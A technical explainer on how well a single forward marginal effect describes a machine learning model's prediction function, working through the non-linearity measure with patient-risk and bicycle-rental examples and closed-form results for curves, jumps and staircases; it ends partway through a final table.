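# Measuring how well a single local effect describes a model's prediction function

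## What a single local effect says about a model, and what it leaves out

A local effect is a number that summarises how a model's prediction for a single case changes when one or more of the inputs change. For example, being ten years older might raise a patient's predicted risk of diabetes by 5%. Researchers in interpretable machine learning compute local effects because most modern models have no coefficients that a person could read off.

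Someone told that ten more years of age add 5% to a patient's predicted risk might assume that five more years would add 2.5%. Whether they are right depends on what the model predicts for the ages in between, which aren't used to compute the 5%. *Marginal effects for non-linear prediction functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to motivate a score for how linear a model is along a chosen change. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the patient is 50, the predicted risk is 20%, and "5%" means five percentage points, so the prediction at age 60 is 25%.

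### Prediction functions, and local against global explanations

The inputs to a model are its features. For the patient, these might be age, body weight and blood pressure. Training produces a prediction function, a fixed rule that takes a full set of feature values, x, and returns a number, f(x). If the model estimates a quantity, such as a day's bicycle rentals, f(x) is the estimate. For models that sort cases into classes, *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) takes f(x) to be the score or probability for one class of interest, here "has diabetes".

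In a linear regression without interactions, a feature has the same effect everywhere. If the coefficient for age is 0.5 percentage points, one more year adds 0.5 points to the prediction for every patient at every age, and five years add half of what ten years add. A local explanation, which concerns one case, then coincides with a global explanation, which concerns the whole population. *NIMO* (Xu, Negri and Roth, 2025) uses a patient's age to distinguish the two. The local question is how a small change in age affects this patient's risk, given the patient's weight and other characteristics, while the global question is how age influences risk across the population.

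The effect for one observation can differ from the average effect when the prediction function is curved or features interact. This happens even in logistic regression, a standard tool for predicting medical risk, because it passes a linear sum through an S-shaped curve. In more flexible models, the gap can be very large. Löwe and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., then raised the temperature by 5 degrees Celsius and left the other features unchanged. For one day with a recorded temperature of 8 degrees, the prediction rose by 2,699 rentals, compared with an average of 307 over the data set. Predictions rose by an average of 728 rentals on days cooler than about 16 degrees and fell by an average of 196 on warmer days.

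The figure of 307 is a poor guide to most individual days, which is a good reason to prefer local effects. But a local effect also leaves out detail. The figure of 2,699 covers a change from 8 to 13 degrees, and the model could have produced most of that gain in the first degree or the last.

### The derivative and the forward difference

Statisticians usually call a local effect a "marginal effect", and they use the term for two different quantities. The more common one is the derivative marginal effect, the slope of the prediction function at x. For a single feature it is the limit of

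[f(x + h) − f(x)] / h

as the change h shrinks towards zero, with all other features fixed. Arel-Bundock (2026), in *Model to Meaning*, a textbook on interpreting statistical models, uses "slope" and "marginal effect" interchangeably in this sense. The book's chapter *Slopes* lists "trend", "velocity" and "partial effect" as further names in use. Recent machine learning work keeps the same definition: Xu and colleagues define the effects in their own model, a linear regression whose coefficients a neural network adjusts for each case, through an infinitesimal change in a feature.

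Doctors and patients have little use for the effect of an infinitesimal change, so people read the slope as the effect of one more unit. *Slopes* warns that this reading is an approximation, valid only for small changes near the starting point.

The second quantity is the forward marginal effect (FME). The analyst picks a step size h, for instance ten years, and subtracts one prediction from another:

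FME = f(x + h) − f(x)

The FME is a change in prediction rather than a rate of change, because it involves no limit and no division by h. The same definition works when several features change at once. If the patient ages by ten years and gains 5 kg, h is the pair (10 years, 5 kg), and the FME is still a single number, the prediction after both changes minus the prediction before them. Scholbeck and colleagues extend this subtraction to categorical features, where the analyst replaces the observed category with another, such as "smoker" with "non-smoker". There are no intermediate values between two categories, so linearity is only a question for continuous features.

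A logistic curve from *Slopes* shows how far the two quantities can diverge. The predicted probability is

p(X) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−1 + 0.5X))

At X = −5 the probability is 2.9% and the slope is about 1.4 percentage points per unit. Extending the tangent over five units predicts a rise of 7.1 points. The actual probability at X = 0 is 26.9%, a rise of 24.0 points, so the tangent misses about 70% of the change. It misses this much because the curve steepens between the two points, which the slope at X = −5 does not reflect. Scholbeck and colleagues show a similar case with a step of one unit, where the tangent's error is almost as large as the true change.

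The FME has no such error, because it is the difference between two of the model's actual predictions. But it gives no information about the predictions in between. At X = −2.5, halfway through the step, the probability is 9.5%, which is 6.6 points above the start. Half of the FME is 12.0 points, so someone who knew only the FME and scaled it down in proportion would overstate the effect of the half step by about 5 points.

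Scaling the effect down in proportion amounts to drawing a straight line, the secant, from the prediction at the start of the step to the prediction at the end. If t is the fraction of the step completed, the height of the secant is f(x) + t · FME. At t = 0.5 the secant has risen by 2.5 points, so the claim that five years add 2.5 points holds only if the prediction function passes through or near the secant there.

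The derivative and the FME agree for a straight line, but they can also agree by accident on a curve, so comparing them is not a reliable test for linearity. On the same logistic curve, a step of 6.5 units from X = 0 has an FME of 63.6 points, and the tangent gives 63.9. Yet halfway through the step, the probability has already risen by 38.2 points, compared with 31.8 on the secant. The curve first runs above the secant and then flattens out, which can't be seen from either the FME or the derivative.

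The patient's five points are compatible with very different models. The table gives three hypothetical ones.

| Hypothetical model | Risk at 50 | Risk at 55 | Risk at 60 | FME for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 20% | 22.5% | 25% | 5 points |
| Single jump at age 57 | 20% | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Rise, then partial fall | 20% | 28% | 25% | 5 points |

"2.5% for five years" is correct only for the model with the steady rise. In the model with the jump, five years add nothing to the predicted risk. In the last model, five years add eight points, more than the full ten years add, and a doctor who relied on the FME alone would not know that the highest predicted risk comes partway through the ten years.

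### Why derivatives fail for tree models

A decision tree behaves like the model with the jump. It sorts cases through yes-or-no splits, such as "older than 57?", and assigns the same prediction to all cases that end up in the same group. Its prediction function is therefore piecewise constant, with flat stretches and sudden jumps between them. Random forests and gradient boosted trees combine many trees, which usually makes the jumps smaller and more numerous, but the stretches between them remain flat.

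The derivative is zero on a flat stretch. Almost every case lies on one, so the derivative marginal effect of age would be zero for nearly all patients, even in a model that relies heavily on age. Numerical approximation does not help. Software typically evaluates the model at two very close points and divides the difference in predictions by the gap between the points. The result is still zero for most patients, and for a patient right at the split, a jump of five percentage points across a gap of 0.0001 years gives an effect of 50,000 percentage points per year.

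A forward difference can capture a jump that the derivative misses. Scholbeck and colleagues fit a tree to data with a quadratic relationship and examine the point x = −2.5, where the tree's derivative is zero. A one-unit step to x = −1.5 crosses a split and gives a non-zero forward marginal effect (FME). They add that the spread of FMEs over a data set can indicate what fraction of cases crossed a jump.

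The step has to be large enough, though. In the hypothetical model with the jump at 57, the FME at age 50 is zero for a five-year step and five points for a ten-year step. Both numbers are exact, but a reader who sees only one will misunderstand how the model treats age.

### Two points on a curve

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the predictions in between. It plots the prediction for one case as one feature varies over a range of values and all the other features stay at their observed values. For the patient, the horizontal axis would be age and the vertical axis predicted risk.

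The derivative marginal effect is the slope of this curve at age 50. The FME is the vertical distance between the curve's points at 50 and 60, and the secant is the straight line through those two points. Scholbeck and colleagues prove that the FME is always a difference between two ICE values, even when several features change together.

For one patient and one feature, an analyst could answer the five-year question by looking at a plot of the curve, but this soon becomes impractical with more cases or features. The bicycle data contain 731 days, which means 731 curves for temperature alone. When two features vary, each curve becomes a heat map, and Löwe and colleagues point out that heat maps for many different cases are hard to compare. With more than two features, plotting is practically impossible, while the FME is still a single number. Visual inspection also leaves each viewer to judge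 what counts as "roughly straight". A numerical score would at least apply the same standard to every case.

### Fidelity to the model and truth about the world

Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does, whether or not the model is right. Xu and colleagues object that post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training, lack guaranteed fidelity. They mean methods such as LIME, which fits a simple substitute model around the case in question. The objection has less force against the FME, which involves no substitute model and no estimation. For any prediction function, the FME is the exact difference in prediction between the two ends of the step. Its fidelity becomes an open question once someone uses it to describe the whole step, as people do when they turn "5% for ten years" into "half a percent a year". Löwe and colleagues accept that an FME along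 a strongly curved stretch does not fully describe the model's behaviour there, even though the number is correct.

An explanation with perfect fidelity to a model can still be wrong about the world, because the model can be wrong. Simulations can reveal such errors because the researcher knows the true relationship. In one simulation by Scholbeck and colleagues, increasing a certain feature by 0.1 truly raises the outcome by 1, but the FMEs of the model they trained on these data averaged 0.92. Each FME gave the exact change in the model's prediction, so the discrepancy came from a small error in the model.

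The shape of the function can mislead in the same way. In another simulation, the true relationship was a straight line over half the range, and the data contained random noise. The trained model, a support vector machine, fit some of that noise and curved where the true relationship was straight. Likewise, a finding that risk rises unevenly between 50 and 60 could reflect a real feature of the disease or a quirk of the training sample, and probing the model can't show which.

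Interpreting a local effect as causal requires further conditions. In the bicycle model, lowering humidity by 10 percentage points raises predicted rentals by 108 a day on average. Löwe and colleagues do not interpret this as the effect of drier air, because temperature influences both humidity and people's willingness to cycle. In *Counterfactual comparisons*, another chapter of his textbook, Arel-Bundock treats a difference between two predictions as a measure of one variable's effect on another only when the conditions for causal identification hold. When they do not, the comparison can still be interesting as a statistical quantity. A rental company, for instance, can use a model that predicts well to plan its stock of bicycles, even if the model's effects are not causal.

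A causal interpretation is particularly weak for the patient. Computing f at age 60 changes the age in the record but keeps weight, blood pressure and everything else as they were at 50, and real people do not age this way. The 25% is the model's output for a 60-year-old with this patient's current measurements, and it may be unreliable if the training data included few such people. It is not a forecast of the patient's own risk in ten years, though it is particularly easy to mistake for one.

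The five-year question is still useful to someone who wants to understand, check or challenge the model. It concerns only the prediction function, so it has a definite answer that does not depend on medicine or causal assumptions. Scholbeck and colleagues propose to answer it with a non-linearity measure, which scores how closely the predictions along the step follow the secant. The score is needed to judge when one number, exact at the two ends, also describes the whole step between them.

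## How the non-linearity measure is built

The non-linearity measure (NLM) has a maximum of 1, reached when every prediction along the step lies exactly on the secant. Despite the measure's name, a higher value means a more linear step. Scholbeck and colleagues first define the path of the step, then measure how far the predictions along it deviate from the secant, and finally compare that deviation with how much the predictions vary overall.

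### The path and the secant

The path supplies the feature values between the start and the end of the step:

γ(t) = x + t · h, for t from 0 to 1

For the patient who ages from 50 to 60, γ(0.5) is the same record with the age set to 55. Features that do not change have a step size of zero, so they keep their observed values. If the patient also gains 5 kg, γ(0.5) is the record with the age set to 55 and the weight increased by 2.5 kg.

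The predictions f(γ(t)) depend only on t, however many features change, so they always form a single curve. The reference line is the secant, whose height at t is f(x) + t · FME. Scholbeck and colleagues write the secant as a list of coordinates, with the feature values first and this height last. Its feature values match those on the path at every t, so the secant and the curve can differ only in height.

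### Why a distance between the curves is not enough

Several geometric measures describe the gap between a curve and a line. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from a point on either one to the nearest point on the other. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets a person walk the full length of one and a dog the full length of the other, without either turning back. A simpler option is to integrate the absolute or squared gap over the step.

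Scholbeck and colleagues reject all of these because the results depend on scale. On the logistic curve from the previous section, the probability rises from 2.9% to 26.9% as X goes from −5 to 0. Over that step, the mean squared gap between curve and secant is 15.4 with the probability in percentage points and 0.00154 with it on a 0-to-1 scale. Neither figure shows whether the gap is large. A gap of five bicycle rentals is small when the step adds 2,699 rentals but large when it adds six.

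Another problem with the Hausdorff and Fréchet distances is that they combine horizontal and vertical distances. On a plot of risk against age, they can therefore change if age is in months instead of years.

### From R² to an integral

Statisticians solved the same problem in regression with the coefficient of determination, R². It divides the squared errors of a model by the squared deviations of the data from their mean, then subtracts the result from 1. The units cancel, and the mean serves as an uninformative baseline that a useful model should beat.

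Molnar and colleagues had applied R² to segments of a prediction function in 2020, but R² is a sum over data points, and there are no observed data points along a step. An analyst could sample some at random, at the cost of an error that depends on how many. Scholbeck and colleagues instead replace the sums with integrals, which is possible because the curve and the secant run along the same path. The squared deviation from the secant is

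(I) = ∫₀¹ [f(γ(t)) − (f(x) + t · FME)]² · ‖γ′(t)‖ dt

and the squared deviation from the mean prediction is

(II) = ∫₀¹ [f(γ(t)) − f̄]² · ‖γ′(t)‖ dt

Here f̄ is the average of f(γ(t)) over the step, so it is a mean for one patient between the ages of 50 and 60, and other patients play no part in it. The measure is then

NLM = 1 − (I) / (II)

The factor ‖γ′(t)‖ appears because these are line integrals, which weight each stretch of a path by its length. It equals the length of the step, √(h₁² + h₂² + …). For a step of ten years and 5 kg, that is √125, or about 11.2, which has no sensible unit because it combines years and kilograms. The path is straight and the point moves along it at a constant rate as t increases, so the factor is constant. It therefore comes out of both integrals and cancels in the fraction, and the rest of this section omits it.

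On the logistic step, the mean prediction is 11.3%. In squared percentage points, (I) is 15.4 and (II) is 46.9, so the NLM is 1 − 15.4/46.9, or 0.67. The curve typically lies about 4 points from the secant and about 7 points from its own mean.

Two details of the definition affect this score considerably: the squaring and the choice of line. Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate the NLM with shaded areas between the curves, but a ratio of plain areas would give 0.39 on this step instead of 0.67. A least-squares line, which minimises the squared deviation from the curve, would give 0.94. It fits better because it does not have to pass through the two end points, but for the same reason it does not describe the FME. A reader who wants to know whether the function is roughly straight could reasonably prefer 0.94, but 0.67 is the relevant number for judging whether half the step gives half the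 effect.

The NLM also depends on the baseline (II), which is large when the predictions change a lot along the step. A fluctuation of one or two percentage points therefore barely lowers the NLM if the risk rises by 20 points, but lowers it drastically if the risk rises by only one. This means a low NLM doesn't imply a large absolute error. A patient whose predicted risk varies only between 20.0% and 20.1% could have a very low NLM, even though the variation is too small to matter to a doctor.

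### What leaves the score unchanged

Suppose someone multiplies every prediction by a constant a, which is not zero, and adds a constant b. The new prediction function is a · f + b. The FME becomes a · FME, because b drops out of the subtraction, and the secant becomes a times the old secant plus b. The mean changes in the same way. In both integrals b cancels inside the brackets and a comes out squared:

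NLM = 1 − a²(I) / a²(II) = 1 − (I) / (II)

The measure is therefore the same whether a model reports risk as a percentage or a proportion. It is also the same whether the analyst studies the probability of having diabetes or of not having it, because the probability of not having it is 1 − f, which corresponds to a = −1 and b = 1.

A non-linear transformation of the predictions changes the NLM. The logistic model is a straight line on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, so the same step has an NLM of exactly 1 on that scale, compared with 0.67 for probabilities. Anyone reporting an NLM for a classifier should therefore state which output it refers to.

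Changing a feature's units also leaves the NLM unchanged, provided the analyst converts the step size as well. For example, a rise from 8 to 13 degrees Celsius is a rise from 46.4 to 55.4 degrees Fahrenheit, so the step size changes from 5 to 9. The halfway point is the same temperature in either unit, 10.5 degrees Celsius or 50.9 degrees Fahrenheit. The model returns the same predictions at every t, so both integrals do not change. When several features change, the analyst can convert each separately.

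Replacing a feature with its logarithm can change the NLM, because it moves the points between the start and end of the step. Suppose each doubling of a blood marker adds five percentage points to the predicted risk. If the marker rises from 1 to 4, the FME is ten points on either scale. On the original scale, the halfway point is 2.5, where the risk has already risen by 6.6 points, and the NLM is 0.80. On the logarithmic scale, the halfway point is a marker value of 2, where the risk has risen by exactly five points, and the NLM is 1.

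Both scores are correct, because the NLM measures linearity in whatever the analyst treats as equal increments of the feature. For a blood marker, there can be good reasons to treat each doubling as an equal increment. Two teams can therefore report different scores for the same model and the same change in a patient.

### Does a second feature affect the score?

These invariances conflict with a remark by Scholbeck and colleagues about one of their simulations. They start from a function of one feature, with g(x₁) = x₁ for x₁ < 0 and g(x₁) = 5 sin(2x₁) for x₁ ≥ 0. They then introduce a second feature, as either g(x₁) + x₂ or g(x₁) · x₂. Only x₁ changes, by a step of 2.

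The purpose was to demonstrate additive recovery, the property that terms depending only on unchanged features drop out of an effect. As expected, adding x₂ leaves every FME unchanged, and multiplying by x₂ scales it. But the article describes the NLM values as "both affected" by the second feature, and that sentence remains in the version marked as corrected in 2024.

This should not happen under the definition. x₂ stays fixed while x₁ changes, so for any one case the sum adds a constant to g and the product multiplies g by a constant. The table shows the calculation for an example step from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 3, with x₂ = 4.

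| Function | FME | (I) | (II) | NLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(x₁) | −5.94 | 14.54 | 9.20 | −0.58 |
| g(x₁) + 4 | −5.94 | 14.54 | 9.20 | −0.58 |
| g(x₁) · 4 | −23.77 | 232.64 | 147.14 | −0.58 |

The score is negative because the mean fits this stretch of the sine wave better than the secant. The score is the same in all three rows, although the product makes both integrals 16 times as large. A plot of exact NLM values over the two features would therefore change colour only along x₁.

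Estimation error cannot explain the discrepancy, since Scholbeck and colleagues evaluated the true functions here and trained no model. Approximate integration is not an obvious explanation either. They used Simpson's 3/8 rule, which takes a weighted average of values at fixed points, and constants pass through a weighted average as they do through an integral.

The one exception is when x₂ is exactly zero. The product is then zero for every x₁, so the predictions do not vary and (I) and (II) are both zero. The fraction becomes 0/0, so the NLM is undefined even though the prediction function is a straight line.

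To avoid this division by zero, *fmeffects*, the R package by Löwe and colleagues, computes no NLM for any case whose FME is zero, according to its source file *R6 Class representing a forward marginal effect (FME)*. This rule skips flat predictions, but it also skips some of the least linear steps, those where the prediction rises and then returns to its starting value. The NLM is defined for these steps and is zero or below, because their secant is a horizontal line and no horizontal line has a smaller squared deviation than the one at the mean prediction.

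A feature that stays unchanged can still affect the NLM if it alters the shape of the curve and not only its height or scale. Scholbeck and colleagues also study a function containing the term 10 sin(πx₁x₂), where x₂ determines how much of the sine wave a step in x₁ covers. As x₁ goes from 0 to 0.5, the term follows an almost straight line if x₂ is 0.1, but curves up to its peak if x₂ is 1. The NLM for the same step in x₁ therefore correctly differs between the two cases. For the patient, body weight can influence how linear the effect of age is, but only if the model's age curve has a different shape for heavier people.

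### Why categorical changes have no score

The NLM is undefined for a change from one category to another, because there are no intermediate predictions to integrate. In the bicycle data, the weather on each day is clear, misty or rainy. Löwe and colleagues changed the weather to rainy on every day without rain and found that predicted rentals fell by 803 on average. For such a change, γ(0.5) does not exist, because the model has no input for weather halfway between clear and rainy.

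The model treats "misty" as a separate label, not as a halfway point between the other two categories. An analyst could code the categories as 0, 1 and 2 and train a new model on the numbers. That model would accept 0.5, so the formula would produce a score, but the score would depend on the arbitrary choice to space the categories evenly.

Counts are a borderline case because a model that takes the number of previous pregnancies as a numerical feature will also return a prediction for 2.5 pregnancies, and the integrals will include it. The resulting NLM correctly describes the prediction function, but part of it comes from feature values that no patient can have.

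Some changes combine both types of feature, such as when a patient ages ten years and stops smoking. Scholbeck and colleagues define an FME for such mixed changes, but the package stops with an error if the user requests one. An analyst can still compute the NLM for the ten-year age change alone, holding smoking status fixed. This gives one value for the patient as a smoker and one as a non-smoker, which can differ if the model's age curve depends on smoking.

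## What the values mean, worked out on simple shapes

Scholbeck and colleagues describe an NLM of 1 as perfect linearity and lower values as increasing non-linearity. At 0, the secant fits the predictions no better than their mean does. Below 0 it fits worse, which they call "severe non-linearity". They suggest 0 as a hard bound, with an optional softer bound between 0 and 1. In their examples they use a threshold of 0.9, which they consider very high, to leave a margin of safety. They concede that the right threshold is debatable. Löwe and colleagues call an FME with an NLM close to 1 a "sufficient descriptor" of how the model behaves in that locality.

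A doctor can't tell from an NLM of, say, 0.9 alone how far the patient's five-year figure could be from 2.5 points, because that also depends on the shape of the curve. For a few simple shapes, we can solve the integrals by hand and compare the score with the error directly.

### One smooth bend

The simplest curve that is not a straight line is a parabola. Along the step, its predictions are

f(t) = f(0) + m · t + c · (t² − t)

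The last term is zero at both ends of the step, so m is the FME. The curvature coefficient c sets how far the curve bends away from the secant. The gap is largest halfway, where the curve lies c/4 below the secant if c is positive and |c|/4 above it if c is negative. The slope changes steadily from m − c at the start to m + c at the end.

Only the last term separates the curve from the secant, so the squared deviation from the secant is

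(I) = c² ∫₀¹ (t² − t)² dt = c² (1/5 − 1/2 + 1/3) = c²/30

The mean prediction is f(0) + m/2 − c/6. Subtracting it from f(t) leaves m(t − 1/2) + c(t² − t + 1/6). The square of the first part integrates to m²/12 and the square of the second to c²/180. Their product integrates to zero, because the first part changes sign at the midpoint while the second is symmetric around it. Hence

(II) = m²/12 + c²/180

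NLM = 1 − (I)/(II) = (15m² − 5c²) / (15m² + c²)

The NLM depends only on the ratio of c to m. It is 1 when c = 0 and falls as the bend grows relative to the net change, reaching 0 when |c| is √3 (about 1.73) times |m|. Its minimum is −5, which occurs when m = 0 and the prediction ends where it started.

The formula is also useful for many other smooth curves, because they look roughly like parabolas over a single step. On the logistic step from X = −5 to X = 0, the FME is 24.0 points and the curve lies 5.4 points below the secant at the halfway point. Four times that gap gives c = 21.5, and the formula then gives an NLM of 0.69, compared with the exact value of 0.67.

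### The secant and the best-fitting line

A least-squares line through the same parabola has the same slope as the secant but lies c/6 lower. Its squared deviation from the curve is c²/180, which is one sixth of the secant's. Its R² is therefore

R² = 15m² / (15m² + c²)

For a parabola, this means 1 − NLM is always six times 1 − R². When c = m, the curve is m · t², which starts flat and ends twice as steep as the secant. The best-fitting line has an R² of 0.94, but the NLM is only 0.625. The secant passes through both end points of the curve, so it lies entirely on one side of a curve with a single bend. This offset accounts for five sixths of the secant's squared deviation from the parabola, and a least-squares line removes it by shifting up or down.

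The table applies both formulas to the patient whose predicted risk rises by five points in ten years. The last column gives the rise after five years, which would be 2.5 points on a straight line. Each NLM corresponds to two possible rises because the curve can bend in either direction.

| NLM | R² of best-fitting line | Size of c relative to m | Rise after five years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
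| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.16 | 2.30 or 2.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.983 | 0.50 | 1.87 or 3.13 |
| 0.625 | 0.938 | 1.00 | 1.25 or 3.75 |
| 0 | 0.833 | 1.73 | 0.33 or 4.67 |
| −1 | 0.667 | 2.74 | −0.92 or 5.92 |

The row for 0 suggests that "severe non-linearity" is a misleading name for all values below 0. A straight line still accounts for 83% of the squared variation in the predictions there. But the secant describes them poorly, so scaling the FME down in proportion is unreliable. The five-year rise could be 0.33 points, about an eighth of what a reader would expect. A negative NLM is therefore a good reason not to interpolate, but weaker evidence that the model has no clear upward or downward trend.

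The third hypothetical model from the first section, in which risk rises from 20% to 28% and then falls back to 25%, is a more extreme case. If its curve is a parabola, c is −22 and the NLM is −2.38. The best-fitting line has an R² of only 0.44, so the doctor could see from either the NLM or the R² that a single effect describes the model poorly.

### How much error is compatible with 0.9

The parabola has an NLM of 0.9 when |c| = 0.504 · |m|. For the patient, the five-year rise could then be 1.87 or 3.13 points instead of 2.5, an error of a quarter. The relative error is larger for shorter intervals. Five points in ten years averages half a point a year, but the model could predict a rise of 0.27 or 0.73 points in the first year. With c positive, the predicted risk rises three times as fast at 60 as it does at 50.

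Scholbeck and colleagues describe the NLM as a measure of confidence in such interpolations, but it involves no probability, so a value of 0.9 does not mean 90% confidence. It does not mean a 10% error either. Because the NLM squares the deviations, the error shrinks much more slowly than the NLM's distance from 1. Halving the error at the midpoint requires raising the NLM from 0.9 to about 0.975. To keep the five-year rise between 2.25 and 2.75 points, the NLM would have to be at least 0.984.

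These figures hold for a parabola, and other shapes with the same score can have larger or smaller errors. Consider an S-shaped curve, 3t² − 2t³, which starts flat, is steepest in the middle and ends flat. It crosses the secant halfway, so the claim about five years is exactly right. Its squared deviations, for a net change of 1, are

(I) = 1/210 and (II) = 17/140

The NLM is 1 − 2/51, or 0.96, well above the threshold. Yet the predicted rise in the patient's first year is only 0.14 points, compared with the 0.5 implied by the FME. The parabola m · t² also starts flat but scores 0.625, mainly because it stays on one side of the secant. The S-curve lies on each side for half the step, so its gaps remain small.

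There is a limit on the typical error that holds for every shape. An NLM of at least 0.9 means that (I) is at most a tenth of (II). Taking square roots, the root-mean-square gap between curve and secant is at most 0.316 times the standard deviation of the predictions along the step. That standard deviation cannot exceed the secant's own, |m|/√12, plus the root-mean-square gap. Combining the two inequalities gives

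root-mean-square gap ≤ 0.134 · |m|

For the patient, this is 0.67 points. A parabola with an NLM of exactly 0.9 has a root-mean-square gap of 0.46 points, which is fairly close to the worst case.

The largest gap has no such limit, because even a very tall deviation adds little to an integral if it is narrow enough. Suppose the model follows the secant exactly except for one month around the patient's 55th birthday, when it predicts five points more. The predicted rise at 55 is then 7.5 points, three times the interpolated figure, but the NLM is 0.91, which passes a threshold of 0.9. A spike like this is contrived for a smooth model but more plausible for a tree that has learned a narrow interval from a handful of training cases.

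### One jump

Tree models need their own formula, since their predictions change only in jumps. Suppose a single jump of size m occurs at fraction s of the step. Before the jump, the prediction is below the secant by m · t, and after it the prediction is above the secant by m · (1 − t). The squared deviation from the secant is therefore

(I) = m² [s³ + (1 − s)³] / 3 = m² [1 − 3s(1 − s)] / 3

The predictions take only two values, the lower one for a fraction s of the step and the higher one for the rest. Their squared deviation from the mean is

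(II) = m² · s(1 − s)

The size of the jump cancels in the ratio, leaving

NLM = 2 − 1 / (3s(1 − s))

The NLM is highest, at 2/3, when the jump is exactly in the middle of the step. It is negative if the jump comes less than about 21% or more than about 79% of the way along the step. It has no lower bound because, as the jump moves towards either end, the predictions become constant along almost the whole step, so (II) shrinks towards zero while (I) approaches m²/3.

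In the hypothetical model with a jump at age 57, a ten-year step crosses the jump and has the same FME of five points for every patient in the table.

| Age at start | Fraction of step before the jump | NLM |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 48 | 0.90 | −1.70 |
| 47 years and 1 month | 0.99 | −38.3 |

The model applies the same rule to all these patients, predicting one risk below age 57 and another above it. Their NLMs differ only because the split falls at a different place within each step. Comparing the NLMs of the patients aged 52 and 48 therefore doesn't show whether age has a more linear effect for one of them.

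Even the highest score, 0.67 for a jump in the middle of the step, is hard to interpret. It is slightly higher than the score for the smooth curve m · t², although most people would call the jump less linear. The NLM depends on the squared distance from the secant, not on smoothness. The best-fitting line does not resolve this, since it reverses the order, with an R² of 0.75 for the central jump and 0.94 for the smooth curve.

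When a step crosses only one jump in a tree's predictions, the NLM cannot exceed 2/3, so it would fall below a threshold of 0.9 wherever the split is. This also limits the case for using forward differences with trees. Scholbeck and colleagues argue in an appendix that the FME has an advantage there because a large enough step will often cross a jump that the derivative misses.

### Several jumps

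A step that crosses more splits can come much closer to the secant. Suppose there are k jumps, each of size m/k, at fractions 1/(2k), 3/(2k) and so on up to (2k − 1)/(2k). The predictions form a regular staircase, and the secant cuts through the middle of every jump. The gap between the two varies evenly between −m/(2k) and m/(2k), so

(I) = m² / (12k²)

The heights of the staircase are 0, m/k, 2m/k and so on up to m. The first and last flat stretches are half as long as the others, and weighting the heights accordingly gives

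(II) = m² (k² + 2) / (12k²)

NLM = 1 − 1 / (k² + 2)

A staircase with one jump again has an NLM of 0.67. The NLM rises to 0.83 with two jumps, 0.91 with three and 0.99 with ten, so three jumps are enough to pass the 0.9 threshold.

For the patient, the three jumps would come at 51 years and 8 months, at 55 years, and at 58 years and 4 months, and each would add 1.67 points. The predicted rise is 1.67 points just before the 55th birthday and 3.33 just after it. One additional year usually adds nothing, even though the NLM for the ten years is 0.91. The score reasonably describes the overall course of the predictions, but it does not justify saying that each individual year adds half a point.

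The NLM still depends on where the jumps occur. Moving them to one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the step lowers it only slightly, to 0.90. If they occur at ages 51, 52 and 53 instead, the predicted risk reaches its final level after three years, and the NLM drops to −0.17.

This also applies to the bicycle data, which Löwe and colleagues model with a random forest. They raise the temperature by 5 degrees and lower humidity by 10 percentage points, then select the days with an NLM of at least 0.9. They say the FMEs for these days almost fully describe the model's predictions for proportional changes in both features. But a random forest has no sloping stretches, so the predictions along each of these feature changes must also form some kind of staircase. A high NLM there means that the jumps are well spread and balanced, but a very small change in the weather need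 not have a proportionally small effect.

### Low scores from small changes

The parabola's formula also shows that the NLM can be low without a strong bend, because the score falls when m shrinks as well as when c grows.

In one simulation, Scholbeck and colleagues train a support vector machine on data from Friedman's regression problem, a standard test function with ten features, in which the third feature contributes 20(x₃ − 0.5)² to the outcome. They then compute the NLM for steps of 0.1. The scores indicate strong linearity for small and large values of x₃ and non-linearity around the middle, and they consider this diagnosis correct.

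The true function is a parabola, so the exact values follow from the formula. For a step of 0.1 starting at x₃, the coefficients are

m = 4x₃ − 1.8 and c = 0.2

The curvature coefficient is the same everywhere. At x₃ = 0, the FME is −1.8 and the NLM is 0.995. At x₃ = 0.45, the step runs from one side of the minimum to the other, so the FME is zero, and the NLM is −5. In both cases, the largest gap between the curve and the secant is 0.05, on an outcome that ranges from 0 to 30. The NLM is lower at x₃ = 0.45 because the same bend is compared with a smaller net change in the prediction.

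The NLM correctly shows that the secant is a poor guide at 0.45, relative to how little the function varies there. But the score would mislead someone looking for regions where the model is strongly curved, because it mostly locates the turning point. It would also be wrong to dismiss a feature's effect as erratic because of a −5 that comes from a fluctuation of 0.05.

### Negative and undefined values

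When the FME is zero but the predictions vary, the secant is a horizontal line at the starting value. The formula for the NLM then simplifies to

NLM = −(mean prediction − f(0))² / (II)

A single arch rises and returns to its starting value, so its mean is well away from that value. For a parabola, the NLM is −5, whatever the arch's height. A full sine wave rises, falls below its starting value and returns, so its mean equals that value and its NLM is exactly 0. Few people would call the wave more linear than the arch. Together with the jump model's −38.3, this suggests that the size of a negative value carries little information about how non-linear the function is. In one of their plots, Löwe and colleagues show all negative values as 0, which hides little that would help a reader interpret individual cases.

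If the predictions do not vary over a step, the NLM is 0/0. Setting it to 1, on the grounds that a constant is a straight line, is a convention that the analyst has to choose. The NLM does not approach 1 as a curve becomes flatter. A parabola with c = 2m has an NLM of −0.26, and dividing all its predictions by a million leaves that value unchanged. Depending on the ratio of c to m, an almost flat parabola can have any NLM from −5 to 1.

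To avoid this problem, the R package computes no NLM when the FME is exactly zero, as its source file, *R6 Class representing a forward marginal effect (FME)*, shows. A step whose FME is a billionth of a percentage point still gets a score. Exact zeros are common in a tree, where many steps cross no split, but rare in a smooth model. For a smooth model, the package will therefore score many steps along which the predictions hardly change, and these scores can be very low for no practically important reason.

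### Reporting the absolute deviation

The remedy is to report both the NLM and the deviation from the secant, with the deviation in the units of the prediction. The three hypothetical patients below all have parabolic risk curves over the same ten-year step.

| Patient | FME (points) | c (points) | NLM | Root-mean-square gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
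| B | 0.5 | 2 | −2.10 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 0.90 | 3.65 | 5.0 |

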